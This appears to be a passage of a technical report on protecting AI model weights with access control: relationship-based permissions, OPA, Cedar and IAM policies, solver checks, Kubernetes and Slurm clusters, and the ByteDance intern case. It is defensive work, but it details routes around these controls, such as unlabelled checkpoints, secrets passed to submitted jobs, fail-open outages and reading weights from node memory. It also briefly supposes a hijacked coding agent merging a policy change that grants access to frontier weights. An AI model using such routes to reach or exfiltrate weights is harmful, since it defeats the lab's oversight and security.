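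An auditor using Zanzibar's simpler Read command could miss people who have access, because it returns stored tuples without applying the rewrite rules. For the frontier checkpoint, it would list the interpretability researcher an administrator named directly but omit everyone on the pretraining project.

OpenFGA's ListUsers command returns everyone with access to an object, and its ListObjects command returns everything a person can access. SpiceDB's equivalent of ListObjects is LookupResources. Either ListObjects or LookupResources can report everything Ines can open, a feature the 2001 draft standard for roles left optional. Conditions complicate the results. When OpenFGA introduced them, its Expand command ignored them, so an auditor would have had to check expiry dates separately.

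Past access is harder to look up. Zanzibar keeps old versions of tuples for a limited time, but Pang and colleagues say that applications can't check access as of an arbitrary past moment. The lab can save the stream of changes that Zanzibar and its successors publish, and use it to reconstruct the links that existed before a leak.

### Fit with research work

Permissions based on relationships suit research because they change along with the work. When two projects merge, the lab can list one project's members as members of the other, which gives them access to all of the other project's runs and checkpoints. Job software can write most of the links automatically, so people maintain little more than the 200 membership tuples.

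The same convenience can give people access that nobody intended. Suppose the pretraining lead adds `project:evaluation#member` to the pretraining project so that the evaluation team can see training results. The evaluation team already includes a group of 30 contractors, who can now read the frontier checkpoint, though the lead saw only one line change. Pang and colleagues note that a single tuple change can require tens of thousands of updates to the Leopard index, which suggests how far a change to a group can spread.

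The lab can guard against this by comparing the list of tier 3 readers before and after each proposed change and asking the security team to approve any additions. It can also require every reader of a tier 3 checkpoint to be on a separate list of cleared people. The contractors would then gain access to the training results but not to the frontier weights. This brings back some central administration, but for far fewer people and files than a full set of project roles.

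Accurate project records matter more than accurate individual access lists. If an administrator forgets to remove Ines from a checkpoint's access list, she keeps access to that checkpoint, but if the lab forgets to remove her from project A, she can also read everything the project saves afterwards. A long-running job that checked her permission when it started may still be running weeks after she has left the project, so the job service should repeat the check whenever it loads or saves a checkpoint.

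The biggest practical obstacle is that storage systems and clusters don't normally check permissions with a service like Zanzibar. Google's products call it before showing a document, but a cloud bucket applies its own policies and a cluster's file system applies Unix permissions. The lab could put a gateway in front of its storage to check the relationships and then read files on the user's behalf, but that works only if researchers can't reach the storage directly. Alternatively, software could periodically copy the relationships into each system's own permissions, which adds a delay before changes take effect. With an update every 15 minutes, someone who had just lost access could copy up to 1.1 TB, more than half of the frontier checkpoint.

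No AI lab appears to have published an account of using Zanzibar or one of its successors to protect model weights. The closest published example is OpenAI's use of AuthZed's managed service for the company documents that business customers connect to ChatGPT. AuthZed reports that the system has processed more than 37 billion documents, each with its own permissions copied from services such as Google Drive. OpenAI controls the application that searches these documents, so it can make the application check permissions before showing a result. Researchers who work with weights, however, often read the files directly from a cluster's file system without going through such an application.

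## OPA, Cedar and cloud policy languages

A lab can write its roles, attribute rules and relationships as text files that a program evaluates at each request. Engineers call this approach policy-as-code. The program is called a policy engine, and it is the decision point. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general-purpose engine with its own language, Rego. Cedar is a language and engine that AWS built specifically for access decisions. Cloud providers also have policy languages for their own services, such as the one in AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM).

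### What changes when rules become code

Without a policy engine, developers write access checks into each application. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a to-do list program that refuses access only after four nested tests. A developer could easily drop a "not" and let in the wrong people. Auditors have to read the source code to find out who has access, and adding a role can mean editing code in several places.

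In the example lab, a policy engine lets the job service, the transfer service and the storage gateway check requests against the same policy, instead of each containing a copy of the rules. OPA also works with Kubernetes, Terraform and Linux logins, according to *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), so one set of rules can cover much of a lab's infrastructure and determine which jobs a cluster admits.

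Because the rules are text, the lab can keep them in Git, which records who changed each line and when. A colleague reviews every change before it takes effect, and the lab can undo a bad one by restoring the previous version. Automated tests can run before each merge. For a rule that keeps checkpoints in their home region, the lab might test a copy within the region, a copy to another region, and a copy of a checkpoint with no tier label. Rego's "with" keyword makes such tests easy to write by substituting invented requests and data for real ones.

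### One request, from query to log

Suppose the transfer service is about to copy the frontier checkpoint to a cluster in another region under approved request 88. With OPA, the decision works as follows:

1. OPA has already downloaded a *bundle*, a compressed archive of policies and data. The lab's build system made it from the Git repository and the project registry. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* explains that the archive can record the Git commit it came from and carry a signature, which OPA checks before using it.
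2. The transfer service, which is the enforcement point, pauses the copy and sends OPA the action, the checkpoint's name, the destination region and the request number.
3. OPA looks up the checkpoint's tier and home region in the data it has loaded, and evaluates the policy.
4. OPA returns "false", and the transfer service cancels the copy.
5. OPA logs the decision. The sample entry in Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* contains a decision number, the bundle's revision, the query, the result and the time.

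OPA's decision log records the revision of the bundle that contained the data behind a decision, but not the data itself. If the lab archives every bundle, it will have the dated copies of its rules and attributes that investigators need after a leak. OPA uploads log entries in batches, so a crash could lose the latest ones, and the transfer service should therefore keep its own record of tier 3 requests.

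With Cedar, the application supplies the relevant data with each request, so its developers are responsible for keeping that data current. In IAM, AWS runs the engine inside its own services and the customer writes only the policies.

### The same rule in three languages

The rule is that nobody may copy a tier 3 checkpoint out of its home region. In Rego, the lab could write:

```rego
package weights

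default allow := false   # refuse unless a rule below allows it

# True if the copy would take a tier 3 checkpoint out of its home region
leaves_home if {
    input.action == "copy"
    checkpoint := data.checkpoints[input.checkpoint]
    checkpoint.tier == 3
    checkpoint.home_region != input.destination_region
}

# Allow an approved action, provided the checkpoint stays in its region
allow if {
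    approval := data.approved[input.request]
    approval.action == input.action
    approval.checkpoint == input.checkpoint
    not leaves_home
}
```

In Cedar, the grant and the prohibition are separate policies:

```cedar
// The transfer service may carry out an approved copy
permit (principal == Service::"transfer", action == Action::"copy", resource)
when { context.approved };

// Nobody may copy a tier 3 checkpoint out of its home region
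forbid (principal, action == Action::"copy", resource)
when {
    resource.tier == 3 &&
    resource.homeRegion != context.destinationRegion
};
```

IAM policies are in JSON, a data format that doesn't allow comments, so the lab would have to delete the ones below before using this policy:

```jsonc
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "s3:PutObject",      // writing a file, which includes copying one
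    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {                 // both conditions must hold
      // the file comes from the tier 3 bucket
      "StringLike": {"s3:x-amz-copy-source": "*tier3-checkpoints/*"},
      // the destination is outside the home region
      "StringNotEquals": {"aws:RequestedRegion": "eu-north-1"}
    }
  }]
}
```

The IAM version is clumsier because the write half of an AWS copy request includes the source file's name but not its tags, so the policy has to name the bucket and the region. A lab with checkpoints in three home regions would need three such statements.

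The languages also differ in how they reach a decision.

| | Rego in OPA | Cedar | AWS IAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between allow and deny | The author decides; here, "not leaves_home" makes the prohibition win | Forbid overrides permit | Deny overrides allow |
| No rule applies | No answer, unless the author sets a default | Deny | Deny |
| Order of rules | Irrelevant, except in "else" chains | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
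| Missing attribute | The rule that needs it has no effect | The engine skips the policy that needs it | "Equals" tests fail, but "not equals" tests succeed |
| Other errors | A failed function usually counts as no answer; contradictory values stop the evaluation | The engine skips the policy | AWS rejects invalid syntax when someone saves the policy |

IAM also combines several kinds of policy. Within one account, a policy attached to either a person or a bucket can grant access, but service control policies (which cover whole accounts) and permissions boundaries can only limit it. The lab would use a service control policy for the region rule, so no team could exempt itself.

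Rego has no built-in concept of allowing or denying, so policy writers must add their own default. *Write Policy*, a guide from the British research facility Diamond Light Source, tells them to set that default to false for safety.

### A missing label

A safe default doesn't protect a checkpoint that has lost its tier label. In the Rego policy, the comparison with tier 3 is undefined, so `leaves_home` is undefined too, and `not leaves_home` succeeds. OPA then allows any approved copy to any region. Cedar also allows it, because the forbid policy causes an error and the engine skips it, leaving only the permit. A comment in Cedar's source code shows that its developers debated other ways of handling errors, but skipping is the only one available.

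NVIDIA's *Writing Cedar policies for Permission Service* includes a sample policy that forbids everything unless a person's "breakglass" attribute, which marks emergency access, is true. Cedar skips the policy for anyone who lacks the attribute, so if ordinary employees don't have it, the policy blocks only people whose attribute is explicitly false. The sample is safe only if NVIDIA's service or its administrators set the attribute for everyone.

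The lab can avoid the problem by making the region a condition of the grant. If the rule allows a copy only when the tier is below 3 or the destination is the home region, a missing tier means no permission. Cedar's validator also helps by comparing policies with a schema, which describes the attributes of each kind of object. It flags any policy that uses an optional attribute without first checking that the attribute exists. If the schema lists the tier as required, the validator accepts policies that use the tier without that check, so the application must still check its data against the schema.

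In IAM, a negated condition such as "tier is not 1" is true when the value is missing. A deny rule for buckets whose tier is not 1 therefore also covers unlabelled buckets, which is safe, but an allow rule for buckets whose tier is not 3 also grants access to unlabelled ones.

### The limits and proofs behind Cedar

*Cedar* has 15 authors, all of whom did the work at AWS, which released the language as open source in May 2023. They wanted software to be able to analyze any Cedar policy, so they left out features that would make this impossible. Cedar policies can't run general loops, call other services or change data. They can search only through sets and the hierarchy of groups, and can multiply a number only by a constant. The set operations listed in the paper don't include counting a set's members, so the lab can't use Cedar to count the people who approved an export. The transfer service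 would have to count them and send Cedar the number, and analyzing the policy wouldn't reveal a mistake in that count.

Cedar's developers also wrote a mathematical model of the language in Lean, a programming language that can check proofs. They proved that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy, that Cedar denies a request unless some policy permits it, and that a validated policy can't cause a type error if the data fits the schema. They also proved that the engine can safely ignore policies its index marks as irrelevant to a request.

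These proofs apply to the model, but customers run a separate program written in Rust. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how AWS compares the two. Every day AWS generates millions of random policies and requests, runs them through both versions, and investigates any disagreement. The proofs uncovered 4 bugs in the validator, and random testing uncovered 21 more in various components. One of these was in an outside package for reading network addresses, which AWS eventually replaced with its own code. The model leaves out the parser, which reads policy text, so only testing covers it.

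### Translating a policy for a solver

An SMT solver is a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, or proves that none exist. Cedar's *symbolic compiler* turns policies into such formulas. It treats the person, the checkpoint and the destination as unknowns, and treats the stored data as unknown functions. The region rule becomes:

forbidden(c, d) = (tier(c) = 3) ∧ (home(c) ≠ d)

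To compare an old and a new policy, the solver searches for a request and data on which they disagree. It returns any such case as a counterexample, and if it finds none, the policies are equivalent for every possible request.

Group membership complicates the translation. If the formula placed no limits on groups, the solver could report a false alarm based on a case that real data never contains, such as team A being inside team B while team B is inside team A. A general ban on such loops would have to cover all possible groups, which might make the solver run forever. Cutler and colleagues apply the ban only to the groups and objects that the policy mentions, and show that this is enough to ensure that the solver always finishes, misses no real problems and raises no false alarms. They say that no earlier authorization language had a translation with all three properties.

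The 2024 paper proved this by hand. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which announced the tool's open-source release in June 2025, says that Lean has since checked the proof. In the announcement's example, somebody splits a photo-sharing policy into three simpler ones. The new version looks equivalent, but it also stops owners from opening their own private photos. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive than the original. The example lab could run the same comparison on every proposed change and send the security team any change that grants new access.

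### The benchmark against OpenFGA and Rego

Cutler and colleagues compared the speed of Cedar, OpenFGA and Rego on three sets of rules. Two came from OpenFGA's examples, modelled on Google Drive and GitHub, and the third came from the to-do list program. For each data size, they generated 200 random sets of users and files and made 500 requests to each. Policies and data were already in memory, and the timing covered only the decision. The engines had to agree on every answer.

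| Rules | Cedar's speed relative to OpenFGA | Cedar's speed relative to Rego |
|---|---|---|
| Google Drive example | 28.7 times | 60.4 times |
| GitHub example | 34.4 times | 80.8 times |
| To-do list | 35.2 times | 42.8 times |

The figures compare median times, averaged across data sizes. In the Google Drive example, increasing the numbers of users, groups, documents and folders from 5 each to 50 each raised Cedar's median from 4 to 5 microseconds, OpenFGA's from 89 to 219, and Rego's from 76 to 676.

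The comparison favoured Cedar in some ways. OpenFGA's in-memory storage is mainly for debugging and isn't optimized, according to its developers. Rego had to work out nested group membership during each request, and according to the paper it scales much better if an application does this in advance. OPA has changed since the tests, which used version 0.61, while the sample log in its current documentation comes from version 1.19.

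The speed differences hardly matter for a lab. In the largest Google Drive test, 99 percent of Rego's requests took about 2 milliseconds or less. At 2 milliseconds per file, checking all 1,000 files of the frontier checkpoint would add 2 seconds to a 27-minute transfer. Policy analysis is a better reason to choose Cedar. The solver averaged 75 milliseconds per question in the paper's tests, fast enough to run on every change, though the policy sets were small.

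### Two safe policies that permit an export

Suppose the lab has these two policies:

```cedar
// Interpretability researchers may read tier 3 checkpoints
permit (principal in Team::"interpretability",
        action == Action::"read", resource in Store::"tier3");

// Evaluation staff may write files to the outside evaluator's storage
permit (principal in Team::"evaluation",
        action == Action::"write", resource in Store::"evaluator");
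```

A reviewer could reasonably approve both, since one sends nothing outside the lab and the other gives no access to the frontier weights. But on storage that treats a copy as a read and a write, somebody on both teams can export the checkpoint. The lab can ask a solver whether any person p, checkpoint c and outside file f satisfy

allowed(p, read, c) ∧ allowed(p, write, f) ∧ c ∈ tier3 ∧ f ∈ evaluator

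The solver would return a counterexample such as:

- p = user "u0", a member of both interpretability and evaluation
- c = checkpoint "c0", in the tier 3 store
- f = file "f0", in the evaluator's store

It would find this even if nobody belongs to both teams today, because it checks every possible staff list. AWS's command-line tool compares policies one request at a time, so the lab would have to build this two-request check itself with the symbolic compiler.

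The lab could fix this by forbidding interpretability researchers from writing to the evaluator's storage. The formula would then require p to be both on the interpretability team and not on it, so the solver would prove that no counterexample exists. But the proof assumes that one person does both steps while their teams stay the same. Like exclusive roles, it doesn't cover a researcher who changes teams between the two steps or colludes with a colleague.

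### Zelkova and other checks on cloud policies

AWS was using solvers on IAM policies before it released Cedar. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) describes Zelkova, an internal AWS service that checks whether policies grant unintended access. Zelkova translates policies into formulas, as Cedar's compiler does. It can also determine whether one policy includes all the permissions of another, according to *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026). *CloudSec* (2023) cites "A billion SMT queries a day", an invited paper by Neha Rungta of AWS, who also co-wrote the *Cedar* paper. The title of Rungta's paper indicates the scale of this work.

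The method suits questions such as whether outsiders can read a bucket. AWS account numbers have 12 digits, so testing every possible outside account would take up to a trillion requests. A solver avoids this by treating the account number as another unknown. Customers can run similar checks with IAM Access Analyzer. AWS added a test for public access to it in July 2024.

Checking a single policy can still mislead, because IAM combines several. A bucket's own policy may grant nothing to a researcher whose personal policy allows access to every bucket in the account. *Checking Information Flow* describes a research tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, that analyzes the different kinds of AWS policy together. Labs that use Azure have less research to draw on, according to *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach*.

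### Policies written by language models

Labs may want language models to write their policies, and they can use solvers to measure how well the models do it. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AutoCedar* on 200 written requirements with known correct Cedar policies. A model that wrote the policy directly produced one equivalent to the correct policy in 132 cases (66 percent). Their system, which breaks requirements into small statements for review and then checks the policy against them, raised this to 178 (89 percent).

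Another test used 316 access requests and also required the system to write the schema. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. With direct generation, the schemas could express 253 requests, but the policies decided only 109 correctly. Vatsa and colleagues warn that a generated policy can look correct and still grant access that nobody approved.

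Even with these checks, 11 percent of the policies in the main test were wrong, which is too many for tier 3. The lab also wouldn't have a correct policy to compare with, because if it did, it wouldn't need the model to write one. The lab could let a model draft changes and have the solver list what each change newly allows, since a person can judge that list more easily than the code.

### Who maintains the engines

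A lab that relies on an engine also depends on its maintainers to fix security flaws. OPA has held "graduated" status, the highest maturity level at CNCF, since February 2021. In August 2025, OPA's creators and many of their colleagues at Styra, the company behind OPA's commercial tools, joined Apple, which uses OPA to control access to its cloud services. According to the project, its licence, governance and list of maintainers would not change, and monthly releases would continue. Styra also began transferring several tools to the project, including its commercial version of OPA. More of OPA's development now depends on one large user, although other companies can continue developing the code if Apple stops.

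Cedar is at an earlier stage. CNCF accepted it in October 2025 at "sandbox", the foundation's lowest level. InfoQ's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* (2026) reports that the move brings vendor-neutral governance, and names Cloudflare and MongoDB among Cedar's users. But AWS's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project*, written by the manager of the AWS team that develops and maintains Cedar, describes the governance as still "evolving".

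### Who can change the policy

Anyone who can merge a policy change, sign bundles or edit the data inside them can grant themselves access to the weights. If the lab keeps its policies in the same repository as its other code, a hijacked coding agent that can merge changes could give its hijacker access to the frontier checkpoint. The lab should keep tier 3 policies in a separate repository and require the security team's approval for every change.

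Programs that generate policies create another risk. Cedar's security guide describes a program that inserts user input into a policy template by joining strings. An attacker can enter text that ends the policy early and comments out the remaining conditions, leaving a policy that lets everyone do everything. The guide also warns against using names as identifiers. If Ines leaves and the lab later hires another Ines under the same username, any policies that still mention that username will apply to the new employee.

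### Stale data and outages

OPA makes decisions using the latest bundle it has downloaded, so someone who has just lost access keeps that access until OPA downloads an updated bundle. A sample configuration in its documentation checks for a new bundle every 10 to 20 seconds, but the delay is much longer if the system that builds the bundles reads the project registry only once an hour.

If OPA can't download a new bundle, or the bundle's signature is invalid, it continues to use the old one. This keeps the lab running, but an attacker who blocks or corrupts updates can prevent the lab from revoking access. OPA's status reports include the time of the last successful update, according to Open Policy Agent's *Managing OPA*, so the lab can raise an alarm when that time is more than a few minutes old.

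If the engine stops, each enforcement point must either refuse every request (fail closed) or allow every request (fail open). If the lab is training on 10,000 processors at $2 an hour each and the job can't reload its checkpoint, failing closed wastes $20,000 an hour. Failing open is worse for tier 3, because anyone who can crash the engine or cut its network connection can then read the weights.

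The response to an outage can depend on the request. Moves, exports and deletions can usually wait an hour, so they should fail closed. A training job that has already passed a check could keep permission to reload the same checkpoint for a limited time. The lab can also make outages rarer by running a copy of OPA on each machine and storing the latest policy bundle on its disk. sysdesign-wiki's *S3 as policy bundle source for availability* quotes the retailer Zalando as saying that it serves its bundles from AWS storage so that OPA can still download them when its policy management software fails.

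### Paths around the engine

A solver's proof covers only the requests that reach the engine. Even if the proof shows that no policy allows a tier 3 checkpoint to leave its region, a signed storage link like the one Microsoft's researchers published could still let anybody download it. The proof also depends on the labels being correct. If a job saves a fine-tuned copy of the frontier model as tier 1, the engine will follow the policy and allow the copy to leave.

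None of the three region policies stops a researcher from reading the files and uploading them elsewhere as new ones. In the IAM version, the deny rule doesn't apply because the upload request doesn't include a source file. In the other two, no system queries the policy engine about the copy. IAM is at least hard to bypass inside AWS, because the storage service enforces it. Once a training job has loaded the weights onto a cluster, their protection depends on the cluster's permissions.

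## Access control on shared GPU clusters under Kubernetes and Slurm

Training jobs run on clusters of networked machines, called nodes, that typically hold eight GPUs each. A researcher submits a job to a scheduler, which starts it when enough GPUs are free. Many labs use Kubernetes or Slurm for this. Kubernetes began as a system for running web services, and OpenAI used it for its research jobs in 2024. Slurm comes from scientific supercomputing.

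Suppose project B has permission to fine-tune the frontier checkpoint and Ines submits the job. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter, or 16 TB for this model. Ines requests 128 GPUs with 192 GB each, which fill 16 nodes. Her request must pass a series of checks before the job can read the weights, and most of them don't concern the checkpoint.

### Ines's job under Kubernetes

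According to Kubernetes, a request goes through authentication, authorization and admission control before the cluster stores it. The whole path looks like this:

1. **Authentication.** The API server, which receives all requests, checks Ines's token to establish her username, and often her groups. Kubernetes has no user records of its own, so it relies on the lab's identity service.
2. **Authorization.** The server checks whether Ines may create jobs in project B's namespace, a named section of the cluster. If the lab has configured several authorizers, approval from one is enough.
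3. **Admission control.** The server inspects the contents of the job, and may change them. One objection is enough to reject the job.
4. **Pod creation.** A component called the job controller creates the job's pods. A pod is a group of containers that run together on one node. The controller makes these requests under its own identity, so authorization no longer depends on Ines's rights. Admission control runs again for each pod.
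5. **Placement.** The scheduler picks nodes with enough free GPUs.
6. **Startup.** Software on each node starts the containers and gives them the storage, keys and account token that the job description lists.
7. **Reading the checkpoint.** If the weights are on a mounted file system, it checks the user and group numbers of the process in the container. If they are in a bucket, the storage service checks the job's credentials, which usually belong to a service account (an identity for programs).

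Only the seventh step controls access to the weights, and by then the request may no longer include Ines's name. If the bucket's log records the reader as `trainer-b`, investigators would need Kubernetes's records to find out who started the job.

### Roles that can only add rights

Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes how the second step works. A permission joins a verb, such as "get", "create" or "delete", to a type of resource, such as jobs or pods. A Role is a list of permissions within one namespace. Project B's might be:

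```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: project-b
  name: job-runner
rules:
- apiGroups: ["batch"]      # the family of resources that includes jobs
  resources: ["jobs"]
  verbs: ["create", "get", "list", "delete"]
```

A RoleBinding then gives `job-runner` to people, groups or service accounts. In the NIST model's terms, Roles are the permission assignment and RoleBindings are the user assignment. A ClusterRole belongs to no namespace, so the lab can write one role and bind it separately in all 20 projects. A ClusterRoleBinding grants the role across the whole cluster, which a research lab rarely wants.

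Nobody can change the role that an existing binding refers to, so an administrator can let project B's lead edit the list of members without letting the lead change what the members may do.

Kubernetes RBAC leaves out the NIST model's sessions and mutually exclusive roles. All of a user's bindings are always active, so the user has the combined permissions of every role they hold. Rules can only grant access, not deny it. If a user still has an old binding in a project's namespace, an administrator can't override it with a new rule and has to find and delete it.

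The combined permissions of several roles are also easy to underestimate. NVIDIA's *RBAC and Security* describes two roles held by the pods of AIPerf, a tool that measures how fast AI models respond. Administrators install a narrow role, and the software creates a broader one for each job. A reviewer who checked only the narrow role would miss that the pods can also read the namespace's configuration files and logs.

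A lab that needs deny rules can put an external authorizer, such as OPA, ahead of Kubernetes' built-in role checks. Members of the built-in `system:masters` group still bypass both checks.

### Why the right to start jobs reaches further

The `job-runner` role doesn't let Ines read secrets, the Kubernetes objects that store passwords and keys. But the Kubernetes guide *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that permission to create workloads in a namespace implicitly gives access to the namespace's secrets and storage volumes, and to the rights of every service account in it.

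A job description can name any secret or service account in its namespace. When the job starts, Kubernetes passes it to the containers without checking whether Ines, who submitted the job, could read it directly. This is useful when a job needs a database password that its author doesn't need to see. But Ines chooses the program that runs in the containers, so she can use whatever they receive.

If the example lab put all its projects in one namespace and kept the key to the frontier checkpoint there, anyone who could submit a job could read the frontier weights. A strict bucket policy wouldn't prevent this, since every request would come from an approved service account. The Kubernetes documentation recommends treating boundaries within a namespace as weak and using separate namespaces for different levels of trust. The lab would need at most 60 namespaces, as with its storage buckets, and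 could let only its job service create workloads in the tier 3 namespaces.

NVIDIA removed a permission of this kind from AIPerf, whose benchmark pods could create new sets of jobs. An attacker who took over one pod could therefore have run any container under the same service account. According to NVIDIA, the pods can no longer create, replace or delete anything, and automated tests fail if a developer restores the permission.

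Other permissions also allow more than their names suggest. Anyone who can list secrets can also read their contents. The default "edit" role can't change roles, but it can read secrets and run pods as any service account in the namespace. A lab might easily give a monitoring tool "get" permission on `nodes/proxy`, which sounds read-only. That permission lets its holder run commands in every pod on a node, bypassing both admission control and the audit log.

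### Admission policies and project namespaces

Authorization depends on who is asking and what type of object they want to create. Admission control can also examine what is in the object. The example lab could require every pod in project B's tier 3 namespace to:

- run as `trainer-b`, a service account that can read only the checkpoint project B has permission to use
- use a container image that the security team has approved
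- mount no folders from the node itself and run without special privileges

Kubernetes' built-in PodSecurity controller can enforce the third rule, and administrators can write the others as validation policies. The lab should apply these rules to pods as well as jobs, because people can create pods directly or through other kinds of workload.

According to the Kubernetes documentation, admission control can't block reads because requests to get, list or watch objects never pass through it. The labels on a namespace determine how strictly the PodSecurity admission controller treats its pods, so anyone who can edit those labels may be able to loosen the rules.

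According to the Kubernetes documentation, once a node has downloaded a container image, any user's pod on that node can run it by name without a permission check. This can expose model weights that labs package inside images. The AlwaysPullImages controller prevents this by requiring every pod to present valid credentials for its images, but Kubernetes 1.36 doesn't enable it by default.

Many labs don't manage these pieces by hand. NVIDIA sells Run:ai, a layer over Kubernetes that shares GPUs among teams. According to NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices*, an administrator gives someone a role within a project, a department or a cluster, and the software translates that role into Kubernetes permissions. Run:ai can also create a namespace for each new project. The roles work across several clusters, so moving Ines from project A to project B takes one change. The Kubernetes permissions still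 apply if she bypasses Run:ai and uses Kubernetes's own tools.

This layout suits the example lab, but two settings need attention. Workloads can mount folders from the node unless a policy forbids it. Policies can also fix the user ID that containers run as, and NVIDIA's sample sets it to 1000. If the lab copied that ID into every project's policy, a shared file system couldn't distinguish Ines's jobs from anyone else's. Each person needs a separate user ID, or at least each project needs its own group ID.

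### The same job under Slurm

On a Slurm cluster, Ines first connects to a login node. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing center, users can log in through their home institution's multi-factor system and register their own login keys, as *Securing HPC using Federated Authentication* (2019) describes. Ines then submits a script that names an account, a partition and perhaps a quality of service:

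| Slurm record | Example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Account | `project-b` | Whose budget of computing time pays for the job |
| Association | Ines, `project-b`, cluster 1 | Whether Ines may charge that account, and how much |
| Partition | `large-gpu` | A set of nodes, who may use them and for how long |
| Quality of service | `urgent` | The job's priority, and limits such as 256 GPUs per project |

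Slurm's controller checks that the association exists, that the partition accepts the account and that the requested 128 GPUs fit within the limits. It enforces associations and limits only if an administrator has turned enforcement on. A lab can also add its own script to inspect or change jobs on submission, which works much like admission control in Kubernetes.

When 16 nodes are free, a Slurm program on each one starts Ines's processes under her own user ID and groups. The processes open the checkpoint on a parallel file system, which spreads files over many servers so that thousands of processes can read them at once. The file system checks her user and group IDs against each file's owner, group and permissions. Unlike a Kubernetes job that uses a service account, her job accesses the weights under her own identity.

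The four Slurm records contain no information about files. If the job runs for 48 hours, it uses 6,144 GPU-hours, and project B's limits may well prevent Ines from running it twice. But a job that copies the frontier checkpoint needs no GPUs and finishes in 27 minutes, so even a researcher with the smallest allowance of computing time could run it if the file permissions let them read the weights.

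When Ines leaves project A, the lab therefore has to delete her Slurm association with the project and remove her from its Unix group. Deleting the association stops her from using project A's computing time, but if she is still in the group, she can read the project's checkpoints from a job charged to project B. Removing her from the group doesn't affect jobs that are already running, because a Linux process normally keeps the groups it had when it started. The lab should also cancel any of her jobs that still depend on project A's files.

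### Administrators and weights in memory

Someone with administrator rights on a node can generally read the memory of any program running there. They can often access the shared files too, because many parallel file systems trust the user ID that a node sends, and an administrator can run programs under another user's ID.

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CLOAKLM* that weights sit unencrypted in GPU memory while a model runs. Confidential computing, a hardware feature that isolates a program from the rest of its machine, controls which software may read that memory but doesn't encrypt its contents. They cite an added delay of 10 to 20 percent from using it. Their own method scatters the weights around GPU memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble, but it isn't meant to stop an attacker who fully controls the host.

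How much of the model one administrator could see depends on how the job divides the weights among nodes. If each of Ines's 16 nodes only ever holds its own share, a node contains 125 GB of the 2 TB, and four nodes hold the quarter that RAND thinks might already be dangerous. In a common alternative, the nodes store separate shares but gather each layer's full weights as they need that layer, so all the weights pass through every node.

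A lab that adopts RAND's limit of 20 people who may copy the weights should count everyone who has administrator rights on the nodes that run tier 3 jobs or can start privileged containers on them.

### Separating users at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

Ordinary users can also learn about one another's work, because shared supercomputers are quite open by default. Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024) describe in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* how MIT Lincoln Laboratory closed many of these leaks. They observe that nearly every supercomputer user writes code but few are trained software developers. They judged it unrealistic to secure all that code, so they changed the system around it.

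| What other users could see or reach | Setting that prevents it | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Running programs and their command lines | `hidepid=2` on Linux's process directory | Support staff need a special tool to see the programs |
| Queued jobs, with their names and folders | Slurm's `PrivateData` option | Users can't see whose jobs are ahead of theirs |
| Programs on the same compute node | One user per node, and logins only to nodes running one's own jobs | Processors and GPUs may sit idle |
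| Files | A modified Linux kernel that blocks sharing outside approved groups | Staff must set up groups; file names in temporary folders stay visible |
| Network services | A firewall that compares the users at both ends | Some direct connections over InfiniBand, a fast cluster network, aren't covered |
| Data left in GPU memory | A script that clears the GPU after each job | Each site has to install the script |

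The file restrictions are stricter than ordinary Unix permissions, under which the owner of a file can open it to everyone with one command. At the laboratory, this command has no effect for ordinary users. They can share files only through a project group, and a "data steward", usually the project's leader, approves its members. Users don't own their top-level home folders, so they can't open these folders to others.

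The GPU script fixes a flaw in how clusters share GPUs. A GPU can't detect a change of user between jobs, so it doesn't clear its memory, and data from the previous job stays there. In the example lab, that data could be part of the frontier checkpoint.

The best evidence for the approach comes from 2020, when Slurm's developers had to fix a vulnerability that leaked private information. Prout and colleagues had already hidden users' processes from one another, which effectively protected their systems before anyone announced the flaw.

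They concede that some users may find the approved groups bureaucratic, and call such complaints "teaching opportunities". Giving each user whole nodes may cost an AI lab more. If 30 researchers each test code on a single GPU, they occupy 30 eight-GPU nodes and leave 210 GPUs idle, which wastes $420 an hour at $2 per GPU. The lab could let researchers share some nodes for such tests and keep tier 3 weights off those nodes.

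The laboratory's support staff can use a tool to temporarily lift file restrictions and publish datasets, software and AI models to all users. That makes sense for openly available models, but the example lab would have to block the tool from its tier 3 folders. Otherwise, one careless command could give all 200 researchers access to the frontier checkpoint.

These settings separate users who have no project in common. They don't restrict what a project's members do with its files, and someone in two groups can copy files from one to the other.

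### The ByteDance intern and other people's jobs

Someone who can't take the weights may still be able to damage their training. In October 2024, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). It then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in Beijing. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleged that he had tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. It asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology, and said the interference hadn't affected its official projects.

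On a podcast in October 2026, Tian said that another intern had been stopping colleagues' jobs and that managers had done nothing about it, so he used a program GPT had written to stop or freeze that intern's jobs. 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, quotes him as saying he did this about five times in ten days. Tian denied "poisoning" a model and said he lost access to all of the company's systems soon after the company found him out.

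Former colleagues responded with a much more serious account. They allege that the interference began in March 2024, affected several projects, and involved changes to shared files, some made with administrator rights. 凤凰网's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026), a Chinese news report, stresses that these are one side's allegations and that the courts have yet to settle the matter.

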